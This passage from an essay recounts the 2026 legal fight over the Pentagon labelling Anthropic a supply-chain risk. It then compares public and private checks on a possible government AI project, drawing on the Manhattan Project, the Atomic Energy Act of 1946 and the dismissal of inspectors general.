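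Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during a six-month transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defence. Several agencies began cutting off Claude that day.

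In early March the Pentagon made the designation formal under two statutes. The law firm Jones Walker explains that this is why Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures within a month, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had not given the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also held that no statute allowed Hegseth to order the wider boycott.

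The government's entire written justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, dated after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a war. But the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot fully inspect. Two days after the memo's date, Michael emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

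In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work, Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

The judges disagreed over what it means to "manipulate" a product. The California case concerned a law about sabotage by an "adversary", but the D.C. Circuit was applying a broader 2018 law that covers "any person" who might manipulate a product so that it stops doing its job. Judge Gregory Katsas held that motive does not matter under that law. He accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch, but said that it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use the same version for ever. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought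 Congress meant deceptive subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The two courts also disagreed about the government's motives. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit's majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term it considered essential, not for its views on regulating AI. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings could stand for now.

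On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

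### Two worries from one dispute

Supporters of state control can point out that nobody elected Amodei, and that elected officials should decide how the army fights and whom the government may watch. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute says a company may decline the government's business but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Michael also said that Anthropic had offered to grant exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called it in real time, and a commander who had to make that call during an operation would have reason to complain.

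Whether Anthropic's limits amounted to a veto depends on how easily the Pentagon could replace Claude. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers. If so, Anthropic was only declining a sale, and he could have bought a different model without punishing anyone. But his threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude makes sense only if he thought Claude was hard to replace. If one lab pulled well ahead of the others, its chief executive's contract terms would limit what the state could do.

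The dispute is at least as good evidence for the opposite worry, that the state may punish a company for having limits at all. The Pentagon was free to end its own contracts, as Lin stressed, but Trump and Hegseth went much further. The US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted unrebutted evidence that the measures could have cost Anthropic billions of dollars in 2026. Other labs could see what refusing might cost them. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

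In this dispute the government was trying to remove a safety limit and Amodei resisted, so the dispute is poor evidence about whether officials would stop a reckless chief executive. It does show that the executive branch can put enormous pressure on a lab within hours, and may do so for purposes that have little to do with safety. A licensing agency under the same president could use its powers in the same way.

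The courts did fairly well, but less well once the case turned on national security. Lin blocked the wider boycott quickly enough to prevent most of the damage. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing, partly because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing Katsas and another judge doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth at all. Nearly every case about a government project to build superintelligence would involve national security, so judges would probably defer to such a project more often than they do to a company.

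### Congress and the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the obvious precedent for a secret government project of this kind. The Army took charge of it in 1942 and was already building the project's main factories by the time the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told seven of the 531 members of Congress about the bomb. He told three leaders of the House of Representatives in February 1944 and four senators in June.

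Congressional leaders agreed to get the money approved without telling their colleagues what it was for. The Army hid its requests in broad lines of the military budget, and most members voted for them without knowing about the bomb. The project had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945. Congress formally controlled the spending, but the War Department and the president held the real authority because almost nobody in Congress knew enough to object.

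As a senator, Harry Truman led a committee that investigated waste in war spending, and in 1943 he asked about a huge plant in Washington state. Stimson told him it was part of a secret project, and Truman agreed not to pursue it. He learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. In May, after one congressman objected to approving money without knowing what it was for, five House members visited the project's plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

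There were decent reasons for this secrecy. The United States was at war and feared that Germany was also building a bomb, and a debate in Congress would have revealed the project to the enemy. But supporters of a government AI project expect a similar race with China, so they should also expect officials to ask legislators for the same kind of trust.

Congress oversaw the atomic programme much better after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took the programme away from the Army and gave it to a civilian commission of five people, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. It also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy with nine members from each chamber, and no more than five of each nine could belong to the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee also had its own staff, so its members no longer had to take an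 official's word for what the programme was doing.

Overseers can be well informed and still push for speed. In 1949 most of the commissioners, and the scientists who advised them, opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The joint committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed Truman to go ahead, and Truman did so in January 1950. An AI committee that feared losing a race might likewise press a careful project leader to move faster.

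### The dismissal of inspectors general

Since 1978 Congress has also relied on inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies and report to both Congress and the agency's head. They can demand the agency's documents, and employees can bring them complaints about secret work that they could not take to a journalist. An inspector general can't order a project to stop, but would be among the officials most likely to notice that the project's leader was misusing it.

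On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including the Pentagon's. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that he had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, because he could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

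The Pentagon's inspector general was weak even before this. The defence secretary can block an investigation into certain sensitive subjects, including operational plans and intelligence, if he judges it necessary for national security. Congress must then be told, but the investigation can stop in the meantime.

Several overseers provide less protection than they appear to if one person can dismiss them all. Suppose a project has three overseers, each with an independent 40 per cent chance of stopping an abuse. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent. If the president manages to dismiss all three beforehand half the time, that chance falls to about 39 per cent. Adding a fourth overseer whom he can dismiss along with the others raises it only to about 44 per cent. Adding one he cannot dismiss, such as a congressional committee with its own investigators, would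 raise it to about 64 per cent.

### What state control would remove and add

If the government merged the leading labs, the first private check to disappear would be the staff's ability to leave for a rival, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023 after Microsoft offered them jobs. A researcher who objected to the project's direction would have no comparable place to work, and secrecy rules would stop her from using much of what she knew.

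She could still resign, but unlike Jacob Coxon when he left Anthropic, she could not explain why in public. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition urging Truman not to use the bomb unless surrender terms had been made public and Japan had refused them. They sent it through official channels, and Truman never saw it.

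Outside investors would also lose their influence if the government owned the project, because Congress would supply the money. This would be a smaller loss, since investors have restrained chief executives mostly when they were losing money. If the government directed private contractors, as Aschenbrenner expects, investors would keep their shares, but the companies would depend on a single customer. Directors and trustees might keep their legal powers but have little say over work the government ordered.

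State control would remove the danger that a private company limits the state, but, more importantly, it would leave no company able to refuse the state when the state is wrong. Amodei did not work for Hegseth and could therefore refuse him, and Anthropic could take the government to court. The head of a government laboratory who refused the same order could only resign or be replaced.

In return, the project would come under public checks that private labs largely escape. Congress could refuse to fund it in any year, the Senate could reject its leaders, and investigators could question its officials under oath. The Constitution would also bind it directly, so firing an employee for criticising it might violate the First Amendment, which doesn't restrict private labs. Soldiers and officials have a duty to refuse unlawful orders, and voters can replace the president.

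But removing a president before an election is much harder than removing most chief executives. It takes a majority of the House and two thirds of the Senate, and Congress has never done it. A company's board can dismiss a chief executive in an afternoon, although such dismissals are sometimes soon reversed. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, a president also has at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for official acts, which a chief executive does not have.

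### How the checks compare

The table compares the main public checks with the two most developed private ones. The entries are rough judgements, since several of these checks have never been seriously tested.

| Check | Learns of problems in time | Can order a stop | Independent of the leader | Keeps its power under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | Depends on the company | Yes | Partly | Untested against Altman |
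| Anthropic's trust | Better, with outside reviews | Only through its directors | Mostly | Untested against Amodei |
| California and New York disclosure laws | Usually days or weeks late | No | Yes | Largely untested |
| Attorneys general | Usually from complaints or notices | Usually through a court | Yes | Won concessions from OpenAI |
| White House accord | Perhaps, once auditors start | No | Labs choose the auditors | Weak, because it is voluntary |
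| Courts | Only when somebody sues | Yes, if the law is on their side | Yes | Mixed on national security |
| Congress, over a government project | Badly until 1946, then much better | By refusing money or changing the law | Mostly | Weaker when the president's party is in charge |
| Inspectors general, over a government project | Often | No | No, since the president can dismiss them | Failed in January 2025 |

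Public bodies are more independent of a private lab's chief executive than its board is, but they are less able to act quickly. An attorney general does not owe her job to Altman, but she cannot stop a model on the morning of its release, as OpenAI's less independent committee can. None of the binding rules for private labs would reliably stop a determined chief executive in time, and the accord's auditors would help only if somebody with the power to stop a release listened to them.

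Supporters of state control can reasonably reply that the state could fill this gap immediately by taking command. A president who ran the project could halt a training run the same day, without a statute, a lawsuit or a friendly board. They can add that the secrecy of the 1940s was a choice. Congress could pass a law like that of 1946 before a project began, and the Senate could confirm its leaders, as Aschenbrenner proposes. They might also say that the private checks lost under state control were never worth much, since no board, investor or group of employees has yet publicly shown that it can stop a frontier lab's chief executive from releasing a model he badly wants to release.

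Much of this is right, but a president who could halt a training run could also order one to continue, and could replace the officials who objected. The strength of the reply therefore depends on the law that accompanies the project. That law would have to give a bipartisan committee full access to the work, let researchers take concerns to the committee without the project's permission, and protect inspectors from dismissal more effectively than the 30-day rule did. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, a year after Hiroshima. If events move from week to week, as Aschenbrenner expects, an AI project could not wait that long, and Congress would have to agree on the law while the labs were still private.
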